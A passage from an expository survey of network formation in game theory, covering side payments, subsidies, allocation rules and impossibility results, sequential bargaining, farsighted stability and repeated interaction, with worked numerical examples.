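Binding promises can lead to worse outcomes when players use them to influence one another. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates this with a version of the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If only driver 1 swerves, driver 1 gets 1 and driver 2 gets 2. If only driver 2 swerves, driver 1 gets 2 and driver 2 gets 0. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if neither does, each gets −10.

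Driver 1 can publicly promise to pay driver 2 20 if driver 1 swerves and driver 2 goes straight. Driver 1 would then get −19 from that outcome, which is worse than a crash. Driver 1 will therefore go straight whatever driver 2 does, so driver 2 swerves. Driver 1 gets 2 instead of 1 and never has to pay, but the drivers' total payoff falls from 3 to 2. Jackson and Wilkie identified this strategy in earlier work. It requires a promise large enough to change the game in one move.

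Geffner and colleagues therefore limit the size of each pledge. In every round, players publicly pledge small amounts that depend on the game's outcome, and another round follows only if everyone agrees. Otherwise, the players choose their actions with the existing pledges in force.

In one of their examples, two players get 0 each if both choose A, while player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets −3 if both choose B. If they choose differently, both get −2. Player 1 pledges 1 to player 2 in each of six rounds, payable if both choose B. These pledges change the payoffs from B to 4 and 3, and both players choose it. If either player departs from this plan, both stop pledging and choose A. The cap on pledges prevents any single pledge from disrupting the equilibrium in which both choose A, so that equilibrium remains available as a punishment.

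Their main theorem starts from a non-degenerate Nash equilibrium of any finite game. In simple cases, non-degenerate means that any player who changes their own choice does strictly worse. For some cap on the pledges, the players can then reach the highest possible total payoff in equilibrium and divide it in any way that gives everyone more than in the original equilibrium.

The theorem does not cover the empty network when proposals are free, because a player who proposes alone loses nothing. It does apply if each proposal has a small cost. In the five-player example, a star takes eight proposals, so a cost of 0.01 each reduces its value from 2.2 to 2.12, which leaves 0.424 per player. Since everyone would get more than zero, gradual pledges can support the star.

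But Geffner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not guarantee a good outcome. If the cap is small enough, it is also an equilibrium for everyone to pledge nothing, end the pledging phase and propose no links. The researchers suggest agreeing in advance on a default division, such as equal shares, so that the players do not have to bargain over which good outcome to choose.

### An outside subsidy for the first link

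An outside subsidy can remove the empty network directly. Suppose a foundation pays 0.2 for the first link in the five-player example, 0.1 to each of the two players it connects. They then break even, and any small extra payment gives them a reason to link.

A third player can then link to one of them, who becomes the centre. The newcomer and the centre jointly gain 0.05 from this link, and both are willing to form it if the newcomer pays the centre between 0.10 and 0.15. The first link now also produces a joint gain of 0.05, because it connects the other original player indirectly to the newcomer. That player can pay the centre too, and the foundation can stop paying.

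If every newcomer links to the same centre, the joint gain rises with each link:

| Link | Joint gain of its two ends | Gain of the other leaves | Sum of payoffs afterwards, without the subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Fourth | 0.55 | 0.75 | 2.2 |

However, the players may build a line instead of a star. A fourth player who links to an end of the line of three also creates a joint gain of 0.175. If the fifth player does the same, they form a line of five, worth 1.325. This line is a pairwise equilibrium with direct payments, so the players add no more links.

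If players meet in random pairs and link whenever they jointly gain, the fourth player meets the centre with probability 1/3. The fifth player then meets the same centre with probability 1/4, so the star forms one time in twelve. A line of five forms one time in three. In the remaining cases, the players form a line of four with the fifth player attached to a middle player, a network worth 1.7. The average total is about 1.62.

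The line of five would be difficult to improve later. An end player could drop its neighbour and link to the middle player, which would raise the total to 1.7. But before any payments, this would lower the middle player's payoff by 0.35 and raise the old neighbour's by 0.35, so all three would have to agree. The players do better if newcomers can choose whom to approach. Linking gives the fourth player and the centre 0.3 to share, compared with 0.175 for the fourth player and an end player. The foundation could encourage this by announcing in advance who the centre will be.

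A temporary subsidy is enough to sustain the star only because the leaves can pay the centre. Without these payments, the foundation would have to give the centre 0.1 per link, or 0.4 in total, for as long as the star lasts. The three traders need no payments among themselves, because a subsidy of 0.02 covers the loss on their first link and all three gain from staying once the third trader joins.

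When a subsidy has to be permanent, its cost depends on which links it supports. *Enforcing efficient equilibria in network design games via subsidies* (2011) considers players who split the cost of each link equally among everyone who uses it. Suppose five players are connected in a line to a common source, and each link costs 1. The player at the far end uses all five links and pays 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.28, so this player would rather build a direct link to the source for 1. A subsidy of 1 lowers this player's cost by 1 if it goes to the farthest link, which nobody else uses, but by only 0.2 if it goes to the link nearest the source, where all five players share the benefit.

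### Subsidising links or effort

Governments that want firms to do more research can subsidise collaborations between firms or research within each firm. Dasaratha and Shah (2026), in *Network Interventions*, compare these two policies in a model in which players choose both their links and how much effort to make. Player i chooses an effort aᵢ and invests gᵢⱼ in the link with each other player j. The strength of the link is the sum of the two investments, Gᵢⱼ = gᵢⱼ + gⱼᵢ. Player i's payoff is

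uᵢ = bᵢaᵢ + ρ Σⱼ Gᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ − aᵢ²/2 + Σⱼ sᵢⱼGᵢⱼ − Σⱼ fᵢⱼgᵢⱼ²/2

The first term is the player's own benefit from effort. The second represents the extra benefit from effort when linked players also work hard, and ρ measures how strong this effect is. The number sᵢⱼ is the value of the link apart from its effect on effort. It may be positive for two students who are friends and negative for two who dislike each other. The remaining terms are the costs of effort and of investing in links.

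A planner with a fixed budget pays players for each unit of effort or link strength to raise some measure of their efforts, such as the total. Dasaratha and Shah proved that if sᵢⱼ is zero or positive, the best policy never subsidises the link between i and j. If sᵢⱼ is negative and both players invest in the link, a best policy that subsidises both players' efforts also subsidises their link. Neither result depends on the cost of links relative to effort.

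For example, suppose there are two identical players with b = 1.5, ρ = 1 and f = 40, and the planner wants each to make an effort of 2. If s = 0, a subsidy of 0.1 per unit of effort achieves this at a total cost of 0.4, while link subsidies alone would cost 0.5. If s = −1, effort subsidies alone would cost 0.8, but the planner can reduce this to 0.775 by paying each player 0.15 per unit of effort and 0.5 per unit of link strength.

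When links have value of their own, players who work harder also choose stronger links, so an effort subsidy improves both effort and link strength. A link subsidy has similar benefits, but the planner must pay for link strength that the players would have chosen anyway. When s is negative, players choose weaker links, so this expense is smaller and some link subsidy becomes worthwhile.

The policy can reverse if players choose links without considering how those links will affect their later efforts. Students, for example, may choose friends for social reasons while a school cares about their grades. Dasaratha and Shah proved that the planner should then subsidise only links, if existing links are strong enough to make the effects of effort on other players very large. In that case efforts are already high, so paying for each unit is expensive.

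Kor, Liu and colleagues (2022) study a planner who can change the strength of links directly. With a moderate budget, the best change in a link is proportional to the product of the eigen-centralities of the two players it connects. A player has high eigen-centrality if they have strong links to others with high eigen-centrality. The planner should therefore strengthen links between already central players the most.

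These results do not imply that the foundation in the five-player example should withhold its subsidy. In Dasaratha and Shah's model, one player can strengthen a link without the other's consent, and links can have any strength. Players always make some effort, so if s is zero or positive, they also invest in links without any subsidy, and the empty network is never an equilibrium. Their analysis also considers small changes around the best policy, whereas the five players need a subsidy large enough to create a link that does not yet exist.

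## Rules for dividing the value of a network

Side payments and subsidies reward particular links. Players can instead divide the value of the whole network, either by adopting a general rule before any links form or by bargaining over their shares as they form links. The division determines what each player gains from a link, so it can lead players to keep a good network or break it up.

### Allocation rules

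An allocation rule specifies how much each player gets in every possible network. If v(g) is the total value of network g, the rule gives player i a payoff Yᵢ(g, v), and the players' payoffs add up to v(g). Jackson explains that a rule may describe the payoffs that arise naturally from players' positions, or it may be designed to adjust those payoffs through taxes, subsidies and other transfers. In the five-player star, for example, a designed rule could give everyone 0.44 instead of their natural payoffs, the same division that payments of 0.21 per link would produce.

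Economists often want a rule to meet two conditions:

- Anonymity: payoffs depend on the players' positions and on what networks are worth, not on who the players are. If two players who are alike in every other way swap positions, they also swap payoffs.
- Component balance: the members of each connected group share exactly the value that their group produces.

Component balance applies only if a group's value does not depend on links outside the group. It therefore does not apply to the three research firms, because a link between A and B lowers C's payoff by 1.75 even when C has no links. Where it does apply, Jackson argues that a planner has good reason to respect it, since a group that had to hand over part of its value might prefer to secede.

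### The impossibility theorem

Jackson and Wolinsky proved that, with three or more players, no allocation rule can satisfy both conditions and also guarantee that at least one efficient network is pairwise stable. Their proof uses a single game among three players, in which any one link is worth 1, any two links are worth 1 + ε, and all three links are worth 1, where ε is positive but less than 1/6. The efficient networks are the lines, which have two links.

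1. In a network with one link, component balance gives the whole value of 1 to the two linked players, and anonymity divides it equally. Each gets 1/2.
2. In the complete network, all three players have the same position, so each gets 1/3.
3. The middle player in a line can cut one link and get 1/2. To keep both links, this player must get at least 1/2 in the line.
4. That leaves at most 1/2 + ε for the two end players. By anonymity they share it equally, so each gets at most 1/4 + ε/2.
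5. Since ε is below 1/6, this is less than 1/3. Both end players gain by linking with each other, so the line is not stable.

With ε = 1/12, the line is worth 13/12, but its players need 1/2, 1/3 and 1/3, a total of 14/12, to leave it unchanged.

Jackson and Wolinsky note that the conflict in this game persists when the values change slightly, and that it also arises in larger groups if every network with a link to a fourth player is worth nothing.

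Two familiar rules fail here in opposite ways. One divides each connected group's value equally among its members. The other is the equal bargaining described earlier, in which both ends of every link gain the same amount from it. Jackson and Wolinsky showed that only one rule combines equal bargaining with component balance. It is known as the Myerson value, and it pays players the average of what they would add if everyone joined the network one at a time, in every possible order. With ε = 1/12, the two rules give these payoffs:

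| Links | Total | Equal division within groups | Equal bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0.5 for each linked player | 0.5 for each linked player |
| Two | 1.083 | 0.361 each | 0.694 for the middle player, 0.194 for each end player |
| Three | 1 | 0.333 each | 0.333 each |

The three players create the most total value with two links, but neither rule leads them to stop there. Under equal division, two linked players refuse to link with the third because their payoffs would each fall from 0.5 to 0.361. Under equal bargaining, the middle player gains from a second link, but the two end players then link with each other to raise their payoffs from 0.194 to 0.333.

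### Giving up component balance

If the players divide the total equally among everyone, linked or not, the conflict disappears. Each of n players gets v(g)/n, so everyone gains when the total rises and loses when it falls. Every efficient network is therefore pairwise stable. In the three-player game, each player gets 0.361 in a line and 0.333 in any other network with links.

The difficulty is that this rule has to be enforced. When only players 1 and 2 are linked, they produce a value of 1 and player 3 produces nothing, but the rule gives each player a third. Players 1 and 2 could get 0.5 each by keeping the value for themselves, so someone must be able to make them share it with player 3.

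Jackson and Wolinsky also showed that, under three conditions, only a rule that divides the value of each efficient network equally among all players makes every efficient network stable. The rule must be anonymous, networks of the same shape must always be worth the same, and the payoffs in a network must not change when only the value of a network with one more link changes.

Jackson offers a reason for giving a share to players who have no links. Suppose three players form a line, and every network with links is worth 1. The Myerson value gives the middle player 2/3 and each end player 1/6, even though any of the three could have taken the middle position. It does not reflect this because it is calculated only from parts of the existing network. Jackson therefore proposes a rule based on what each group of players could produce with the best network open to it, which gives each player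 1/3. When the players are interchangeable, as in the five-player example, this rule divides the value equally across the whole society, and an unlinked player receives a share because that player could have taken anyone else's place.

### Asking for less fairness

*Stable Networks* (Dutta and Mutuswami, 1997) studies rules that keep component balance but have to be anonymous only in some of the networks that are both efficient and stable. If every network with links has a positive value, a rule of this kind always makes at least one efficient network stable.

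One example is a seniority rule in the three-player game. When there is only one link, the player with the lower number gets 2/3 and the other gets 1/3. When there are two or three links, everyone gets an equal share.

The line with player 3 in the middle is now stable. Player 3 gets 0.361 and would fall to 0.333 by cutting either link, because player 3 is the junior partner in any pair. The end players would also fall to 0.333 if they linked with each other. No other network lasts:

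- With player 1 or 2 in the middle of a line, that player can drop a link, keep a junior partner and get 0.667.
- In a single link, the junior partner gets 0.333 and gains by linking with the player left out.
- In the complete network, anyone gains by cutting a link.

The players therefore end up in an efficient network and split its value equally. The rule treats players unequally only in networks that do not last, but this unequal treatment keeps player 3 from leaving.

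A second theorem by Jackson and Wolinsky reaches the opposite conclusion under stricter stability conditions. Even without anonymity, no component-balanced rule protects efficient networks in the three-player game when ε is below 1/10. The theorem allows the two players forming a new link to make payments to each other, and it requires that no efficient network give way to an inefficient one. Dutta and Mutuswami require only that one efficient network survive. Under the seniority rule, two of the three efficient lines still break up.

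Their theorem does not cover the five-player example, where a single link is worth −0.2. Jackson describes two other ways to weaken the requirements. One is to require only Pareto efficiency, since equal division within groups always makes some Pareto efficient network stable. In the three-player game, this network is the single link, and any other network would leave one of its two players worse off. The other is to consider only games in which networks of the same shape have the same value and some efficient network gives every linked player at least two links. In these games, there is always an anonymous and component-balanced rule that makes an efficient network stable. The conflict in the theorem arises from players with only one link, like the two at the ends of the line.

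### When equal division within groups is enough

Equal division within groups fails in the three-player game because a newcomer adds less than an average share. Jackson and Wolinsky turned this observation into an exact test. They call a link critical if cutting it would split a connected group in two or leave one of the players it joins with no links. A network satisfies critical link monotonicity if, for every critical link, whenever the whole group is worth at least as much as the two parts together, it is also worth at least as much per player as either part. Under equal division within groups, an efficient network is pairwise stable exactly when it passes this test.

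Nobody gains by adding or cutting a non-critical link in an efficient network, because the same number of people share the total and the total is already as high as possible. Adding or cutting a critical link also changes the number of people who share the total. The line of three fails the test because it is worth 0.361 per person, while a single link is worth 0.5 per person.

The four co-authors pass it. Two separate pairs are worth 6 each, or 3 per person. If one researcher from each pair started a joint project, all four would form a group worth 10.5, or 2.625 per person. With their natural payoffs, the two who start the project gain 0.25 each at their partners' expense. If each group shared its output equally, those two would lose 0.375 each, so they would not start the project.

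The star in the five-player example also passes, because a star's value per player rises as it grows. The table compares equal division across all five players with equal division within groups.

| Network | Total | Share across all five | Share within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One link | −0.2 | −0.04 | −0.1 |
| Line of three | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.033 |
| Star of four | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.225 |
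| Circle of five | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Star of five | 2.2 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Under either rule, the centre now loses by cutting a link, and two leaves who link with each other lower their shares to 0.3. The star is therefore stable without negotiated payments to the centre.

But the empty network is also stable, because two players who form the first link still divide a loss equally, each getting −0.04 or −0.1 instead of 0.

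The circle is also stable under both rules. Without a rule, any player in the circle would gain by cutting a link. When everyone shares the total equally, the same cut lowers each player's payoff from 0.3 to 0.265, and an extra link lowers it to 0.16. Players therefore avoid changes that might have led to another network, and once they reach the circle, which is worth 1.5 in total, they have no profitable single step towards the star.

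Equal division makes it easier for a small group to start a network. If three players form a line and share its value equally, each gains a little, and every newcomer who links to the middle player raises everyone's share. An agreement among three players is therefore enough to start the star, whereas with the natural payoffs no group of fewer than four could gain.

### Demanding a payoff in turn

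The rules so far fix the shares in advance. *Network formation with sequential demands* (Currarini and Morelli, 2000) lets the players bargain over shares while they choose their links. In this game, mentioned earlier, players take turns naming the links they want and the total payoff they demand. Each player moves once and sees what the earlier players announced. After the last move, a connected group keeps its links if its value covers its members' demands. Otherwise, the group loses all its links and its members get nothing.

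The predicted outcome is a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each player makes the best choice at their turn, given how later players will respond. Currarini and Morelli proved that every such equilibrium is efficient if the values satisfy size monotonicity, which means that cutting a critical link in any network lowers its total value.

The three-player game from the impossibility theorem meets this condition. With ε = 1/12, the first link adds 1 and the second adds 1/12, and no link in the complete network is critical. The outcome follows from working backwards. Suppose player 1 names both of the others and demands d. Player 2 has two promising replies:

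- Player 2 can name player 1 and demand everything that remains of the line's value, 13/12 − d. Player 3 can then get only 0, whether or not it joins. In equilibrium it joins, because otherwise player 2 could win it over with a tiny concession.
- Player 2 can ignore player 1 and compete for player 3 by demanding slightly less than d. Player 3 then links only with player 2, who gets almost d.

Player 2 prefers to cooperate as long as 13/12 − d is at least d. Player 1 therefore demands 13/24, or about 0.54, and player 2 does the same. The efficient line forms, and player 3 gets nothing.

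This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the outcome is not anonymous. The players differ only in their place in the order, which determines who gets 0.54 and who gets 0.

In the five-player example, size monotonicity fails because the first link lowers the total value from 0 to −0.2. The theorem therefore does not apply, but working backwards still leads to the star. Player 1 can demand 1.3, the difference in value between a star of five and a star of four. Player 2 can demand 0.8, the difference between a star of four and a line of three. Player 3 can demand 0.1, which leaves 0 for players 4 and 5.

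The empty network is no longer an equilibrium. If player 1 names everyone and demands slightly less than 1.3, the others have more than 0.9 to share, and 0.9 is the most they could produce without player 1. The loss on the first link does not deter anyone, because demands are compared with value only after all five players have moved, so no one has to hold a lone link and hope that others will follow.

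Currarini and Morelli found that the efficiency result also holds if players make a separate demand for each link. They add in their working paper that the result does not hold if players can demand only a relative share of the value instead of an absolute amount.

### Contributing to the cost of links

A planner who wants to build a good network may know what the links cost but not what they are worth to each player. Mutuswami and Winter (2001), in *Subscription Mechanisms for Network Formation*, designed procedures for this case. Players again move in turn, but they announce contributions to the cost of links instead of demanding a payoff. The planner then builds the largest network that the announcements can support. Jackson says that players' benefits increase with network size in this setting, and notes that the paper's positive results cover a wider range of values than Currarini and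 Morelli's.

Suppose a link between two firms costs 6 and is worth 5 to each of them. The firm that moves first offers 1, knowing that the other is willing to pay up to 5. The second firm pays the remaining 5, and the link forms. If the link were worth only 2 to one firm and 3 to the other, their offers would not cover the cost, and the planner would rightly leave it out. The planner can make the right choice in both cases without knowing the benefits, but the first firm must know how much the link is worth to the second.

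Contributions cover the cost exactly, so the planner breaks even. However, the first firm gains 4 and the second gains nothing. Mutuswami and Winter correct this imbalance with a second procedure, which has two stages. According to Jackson, a variation on their game produces payoffs that follow the Shapley value of a related game. A player's Shapley value is the average of what that player adds over all possible orders in which the players can join, and the Myerson value is based on the same calculation. In this example, it is 2 for each firm. *Forming efficient networks* proposes another sequential procedure with efficient equilibria and Shapley value payoffs.

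### If bargaining continues after the last move

Bloch and Jackson object to the fixed order and the definite last move. Both features favour the early players, who can demand so much, Jackson notes, because nobody can make a counteroffer. In his survey, Jackson leaves open whether the good outcomes would survive if players could revise their demands.

In the three-player game, the players would not settle on the line. Player 3 gets nothing from it and could propose a separate link to player 1, with 0.75 for player 1 and 0.25 for player 3. Both would gain, while player 2 would be left with nothing and so have reason to make a counteroffer. No division of the line's value can stop these offers. Any two players can produce 1 on their own, so each of the three pairs would need at least 1 between them. Since every player belongs to two pairs, the three players would need at least 1.5 in total,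 but the line is worth only 1.083.

The five-player star is more stable because no group can gain by leaving to form its own network. Even the four players with the lowest payoffs get 0.9 together, the most any four could produce on their own. The three with the lowest payoffs get 0.1 together, the most any three could produce.

The division of the star's value is less stable than the star. Player 5 gets 0 and would lose nothing by leaving, but the star's total value would fall by 1.3. If bargaining continued, player 5 could threaten to leave and demand part of the 1.3. The fixed ending therefore determines only how the value is divided in the five-player example, but in the three-player game it also determines whether an efficient network survives.

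Bloch and Jackson prefer simultaneous offers because, once players see the resulting network and payments, nobody wants to change their own announcements. The five-player example shows a drawback, since the empty network is an equilibrium in their direct transfer game but not when players make demands sequentially.

The objection is strongest when friends or firms form links on their own, because nothing fixes the order in which they approach one another or stops them from reopening a deal. It is weaker against Mutuswami and Winter, whose planner chooses the procedure and can set the order and the deadline. But the planner must also refuse to reopen bargaining when the last player complains, and be able to prevent private arrangements between players afterwards.

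## Players who look ahead

When players state their demands in turn, each has to work out what later players will do. Most models without a fixed order of moves assume much less foresight. Morbitzer, Buskens and colleagues (2014) point out that players in most dynamic models look one step ahead and ignore the links that others may add or cut in response. Players with more foresight may accept a loss on one link because they expect later links to make up for it.

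### Comparing the present with the end

Economists describe this behaviour with a farsighted improving path. It is a sequence of networks, each of which differs from the one before by a single link. Players who change a link compare the present network with the last one in the sequence and ignore everything in between. Grandjean, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2009), in *Connections Among Farsighted Agents*, use these conditions:

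- two players add a link only if one of them gets more in the last network than in the present one, and the other does not get less;
- a player cuts a link only if that player gets more in the last network than in the present one.

This is enough to start the trade network that Gilles describes. At a link cost of 0.52, A and B compare their current payoff of 0 with the 0.007 they will have once C joins. They form the first link even though it leaves each of them with −0.01 at first. B and C then link because both gain. At a cost of 0.535, where trade covers the cost of the links only in a market of four, the traders can accept losses at two stages for the same reason.

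Grandjean and colleagues find a similar problem in a model of auctions. Two sellers have one item each, and four buyers each value an item at some amount between 0 and 60, with all amounts equally likely. Buyers can bid only at sellers they are linked to, and each link costs the seller 5 and the buyer 1. A seller with a single bidder sells at a price of zero and loses 5, so no seller wants a first buyer, and the empty network is pairwise stable. With two bidders, the average price is 20. After link costs, the seller then gains 10 on average and each buyer gains 9. A seller who looks ahead accepts the first buyer because a second one will follow.

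### Five players can build a line but not a star

In the five-player example, a player who might become the centre of the star refuses the first link, because the centre gets −0.4 and a player with no links gets 0. The other four cannot solve this by linking among themselves first. A player with four links always gets −0.4 and a player with fewer links always gets more, so nobody who looks ahead to the star agrees to a fourth link.

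But the players can reach the line 1–2–3–4–5, in which everyone gets more than zero:

| Players who link | Their payoffs before | Their payoffs in the finished line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 0.3375 and 0.175 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 and 0 | 0.175 and 0.3375 |
| 2 and 3 | −0.1 and 0 | 0.175 and 0.3 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.15 and −0.1 | 0.3 and 0.175 |

The order in which the links form matters. If the players extended the line from one end, player 4 would be at the end of a line of four and get 0.275. Player 4 would then refuse to link with player 5, because the finished line gives player 4 only 0.175.

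The circle would give everyone 0.3, but a farsighted improving path cannot reach it from the empty network. The last link would connect the two players at the ends of the line, who already get 0.3375 each and would lose by moving to the circle. Adding extra links first and cutting them later does not help, since the last player to take a second link always has at least 0.3375 before taking it.

Foresight therefore solves the problem of the first link when everyone whose consent is needed gains in the final network. It does not help when one of them would lose in that network, so the five players form a line worth 1.325 instead of a star worth 2.2. To reach the star, they also need a way to compensate the centre. If they expected each leaf to pay the centre 0.21 for its link, every player would expect to end up with 0.44 and would accept a temporary loss of 0.1.

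### Which networks last

A farsighted improving path can end at a network that the players would leave immediately. In the three-player game from the impossibility theorem, a player under equal bargaining gains by adding a second link, but only until the other two players link with each other. The player's payoff then falls to 0.333, below the 0.5 from a single link, so a player who foresees this refuses the second link.

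Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2009), in *Farsightedly stable networks*, therefore apply their test to a set of networks instead of a single one. A set is pairwise farsightedly stable if it meets three conditions:

- If players change one link and thereby leave the set, a farsighted improving path can take them back to a network in the set where the change has not paid off for them.
- From every network outside the set, a farsighted improving path leads into it.
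- No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

At least one such set always exists. If one network gives every player more than any other network does, the only stable set contains just that network. That network is also pairwise stable, but worse networks may be too.

In the three-player game, the single links and the triangle together form a stable set that excludes the efficient lines. Here foresight deters a link that would have raised the total from 1 to 1.083. Robert Aumann and Roger Myerson published the first explicit game of network formation in 1988. As Jackson describes it, pairs decide in a fixed order whether to link, nobody can undo a link, and a pair that declined may reconsider if a later pair links. Under equal bargaining, the players again stop after one link. Herings and colleagues showed more generally that, under any anonymous and component-balanced rule,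 the farsightedly stable networks may include none of the efficient ones.

Foresight can also deter a harmful link. In the auction model, the efficient network gives each seller two buyers. It is not pairwise stable, because seller 1 and one of seller 2's buyers could both gain by linking. The seller's payoff would rise from 10 to 13 and the buyer's from 9 to 10. That link would lower the payoffs of seller 1's original buyers from 9 to 6, so one of them might leave. Seller 2 could then drop the shared buyer and take on the one who left. Each seller would again have two buyers, and the pair that linked would be back at 10 and 9. Grandjean and colleagues found that the networks with two buyers per seller form a farsightedly stable set.

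For the connections model, Grandjean and colleagues' results depend on the cost of a link, c. When c is between δ − δ² and δ, any star that includes every player forms a stable set by itself. In Watts's process, by contrast, players who form two separate pairs at c = 0.4 may never build a star. A player with foresight who gets 0.1 from such a pair can drop the partner to become a leaf of a star and get 0.85. Grandjean and colleagues conclude that looking ahead may make the star more likely. Foresight does not determine who becomes the centre, and with four players, lines or circles can also form stable sets.

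When c is above δ, the only stable set consists of the empty network if every other network gives some player a negative payoff. With five players and δ = 0.5, this happens once c exceeds 0.75, although the star remains efficient up to 0.875. At c = 0.6, the condition fails because no player in a line of five would prefer the empty network. The lines 1–2–3–4–5 and 1–4–3–2–5 together form a stable set, and each player gets the same payoff in both. In any other network with links, some linked player gets less than in these lines and is willing to cut a link, so the players can take the network apart and build one of the lines.

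Player 2 could raise its payoff from 0.175 to 0.275 by dropping player 1. But player 3 might respond by cutting the link with player 4, after which the players could rebuild the line and return player 2 to 0.175. This is a weak deterrent because it works only if player 2 cares about where the sequence ends and expects the others to rebuild the same line.

Foresight is more effective when players share the value of the network equally. Grandjean and colleagues proved that, under equal division within groups, the efficient networks are the only farsightedly stable set if and only if the payoffs satisfy top convexity. The connections model always satisfies it. Without foresight, equal division made the five-player star stable, but players who started from the empty network or the circle stayed there. Players who look ahead leave both, because each gets 0.44 in the star and less in any other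 kind of network.

### When losses along the way count

The definition of a farsighted improving path doesn't account for how long a loss lasts. Dutta, Ghosal and Ray (2003), in *Farsighted Network Formation*, count every payoff along the way. As in Watts's process, one pair of players is selected at random in each period. The two can form a link with each other, and each can cut any of their own links. Everyone then receives a payoff from the resulting network.

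Players add up their payoffs over all periods, but a payoff in the next period is worth β times as much as the same payoff today. This discount factor β lies between 0 and 1, and players with a higher β are more patient. All players base their choices only on the current network and which pair is active. In equilibrium, no active player gains by cutting different links, and the two active players cannot both gain by reversing their decision about the link between them. Dutta and colleagues proved that an equilibrium always exists if players may choose at random between actions.

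Patience alone does not guarantee that players form the first link, because each prefers others to go first. Suppose any two of the three traders link whenever they get the chance, until two links connect all three. With β = 0.8, two traders who form the first link each expect a total of about 0.011 over all periods. A trader who holds out for one period expects about 0.013, because the other two may form the first link and bear the loss. Linking at every chance is therefore not an equilibrium, even though it is better than never linking. It becomes one when β is at least about 0.89.

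Dutta and colleagues also found payoffs for which even very patient players do not reach the efficient network. In their example, there are three players:

| Links | Payoffs | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 each | 0 |
| One | 1 for each linked player, 0 for the other | 2 |
| Two | 0 each | 0 |
| Three | 1 each | 3 |

Once players 1 and 2 have a link, each gets 1 per period. To reach the complete network, they would have to go through at least one period with a payoff of 0, and would then get 1 again. Player 3 would gain, but cannot compensate them. Dutta and colleagues proved that, if players do not randomise and β is close enough to 1, no equilibrium leads from the empty network to the complete one. A farsighted improving path does lead there, because the payoff of 0 along the way does not count and players 1 and 2 need only be no worse off at the end.

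Two other theorems give conditions under which the players do reach the complete network. If a new link always benefits both players it connects, some equilibrium leads to the complete network from any starting point. For the three research firms, that network is efficient. But in one of the paper's examples, the total payoff falls from 2 with one link to 1.75 with two and 1.5 with three, and players who look far ahead still add every link.

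The theorem most relevant to the empty network allows the first few links to cause losses. It assumes that the members of each group share its value equally, that links outside a group do not affect that value, and that the complete network is worth more than nothing. It also assumes that once a group is worth at least zero, every further link raises both the group's value and the payoffs of the two players who form the link. If players are patient enough, some equilibrium then leads from any network to the complete one, which is the only efficient network. Neither the traders nor the five players meet these conditions, because the complete network would leave either group with a loss.

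The same game can also have a bad equilibrium. Dutta and colleagues describe four players who get 1 each in the complete network. In a network with only one link, the two linked players lose 50 each, and every other network with links also has a negative total payoff. If everyone else cuts all their links whenever they can, two players who keep theirs get 1 each in that period, but in the next each has an even chance of being left with a single link and losing 50. Cutting their links too is safer, so the players abandon the best possible network for the empty one. This is an equilibrium whenever β is above about 0.04, and greater patience makes it harder to escape because the players give more weight to the loss they expect.

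### Limited foresight

In many groups, only some people think ahead. In *Network formation with myopic and farsighted players*, Luo, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch study paths on which farsighted players consider the final network and myopic players consider only the next one. For the three traders, two farsighted players are enough, because they form the first link and the third trader then joins for an immediate gain. One is not enough, because any partner for the first link would be myopic and see only a loss of 0.01. At a cost of 0.535, three of the four traders must look ahead, since the third to join still takes a small loss.

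Adding farsighted players to a myopic population can also destabilize some networks, as Luo, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch note in their work on friendships between two communities. In the auction model, for example, the empty network is stable when nobody looks ahead, but one farsighted seller is enough to make it unstable, because buyers gain from their first link immediately.

Players may also look only a short way ahead. *Local farsightedness in network formation* (de Callataÿ, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, 2024) lets players consider only networks that differ from the present one by at most k links. Three traders need k = 2 to see that a market is worth starting, and the four traders with higher costs need k = 3. The five players need k = 4 to see the whole line from the empty network.

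Even a short horizon requires a lot of knowledge. Players must know what they and others would get in networks that do not exist yet, and they must all expect the same final network. In the line of five, they must also agree on who will be at the ends and which links to form first. Jackson considers foresight plausible in small groups whose members know one another and can predict each other's moves, but he finds it reasonable to assume that players in large networks react only to immediate gains. An experiment by Kirchsteiger, Mantovani and colleagues (2016) produced evidence against both pure myopia and perfect foresight.

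People may not know the network they are in. Cabau and Tenev (2026), in *Bridging Network Gaps Under Limited Perception*, study players who profit from being the only bridge between others. In one version of their model, a player's payoff depends on their position in the whole network, and in another, on how central they seem to be within the part they can perceive. A trader with this limited view might not know that a third trader exists, and would then have no reason to accept a loss on the first link.

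## Repeated interaction

Players who look ahead may accept a loss because they expect others to add links later. They may also keep a link they would rather cut, because they expect others to punish them for cutting it. Such punishment requires repeated interaction, in which players meet again and can make their links depend on how others have behaved. The usual threat is to stop linking altogether, so the empty network that other remedies try to avoid serves as the punishment.

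### The empty network as a threat

Suppose the players in the five-player example play Myerson's partner-naming game once every period. They name partners, links form, each player pays 0.6 per link and receives that period's payoff, and everyone then sees the whole network. In the next period they start afresh and can form any links at no extra cost. They again discount future payoffs by β per period.

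The players could follow a simple plan. Each names two neighbours so that they form a circle, and if a link is ever missing, everyone names nobody from then on. A player who follows the plan gets 0.3 in every period, which is worth 0.3 + 0.3β + 0.3β² and so on, or 0.3/(1 − β) in total. A player who drops one link gets 0.3375 once and nothing afterwards. The circle therefore holds if

0.3/(1 − β) ≥ 0.3375

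which means that β must be at least 1/9. That is a very low requirement: the circle survives even if a payoff next period is worth only a ninth of the same payoff today. A single period without links is enough of a punishment if 0.3β is at least the 0.0375 gained by cutting, so if β is at least 1/8.

No player can gain by refusing to carry out the threat alone, because the empty network is itself an equilibrium of the one-period game.

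The same threat cannot sustain a star whose centre never changes, because the centre gets −0.4 in every period and would prefer a return to zero. But the players can take turns being the centre. If each does so in one period out of five, each gets −0.4 once and 0.65 four times, an average of 0.44 per period, without any payments between players.

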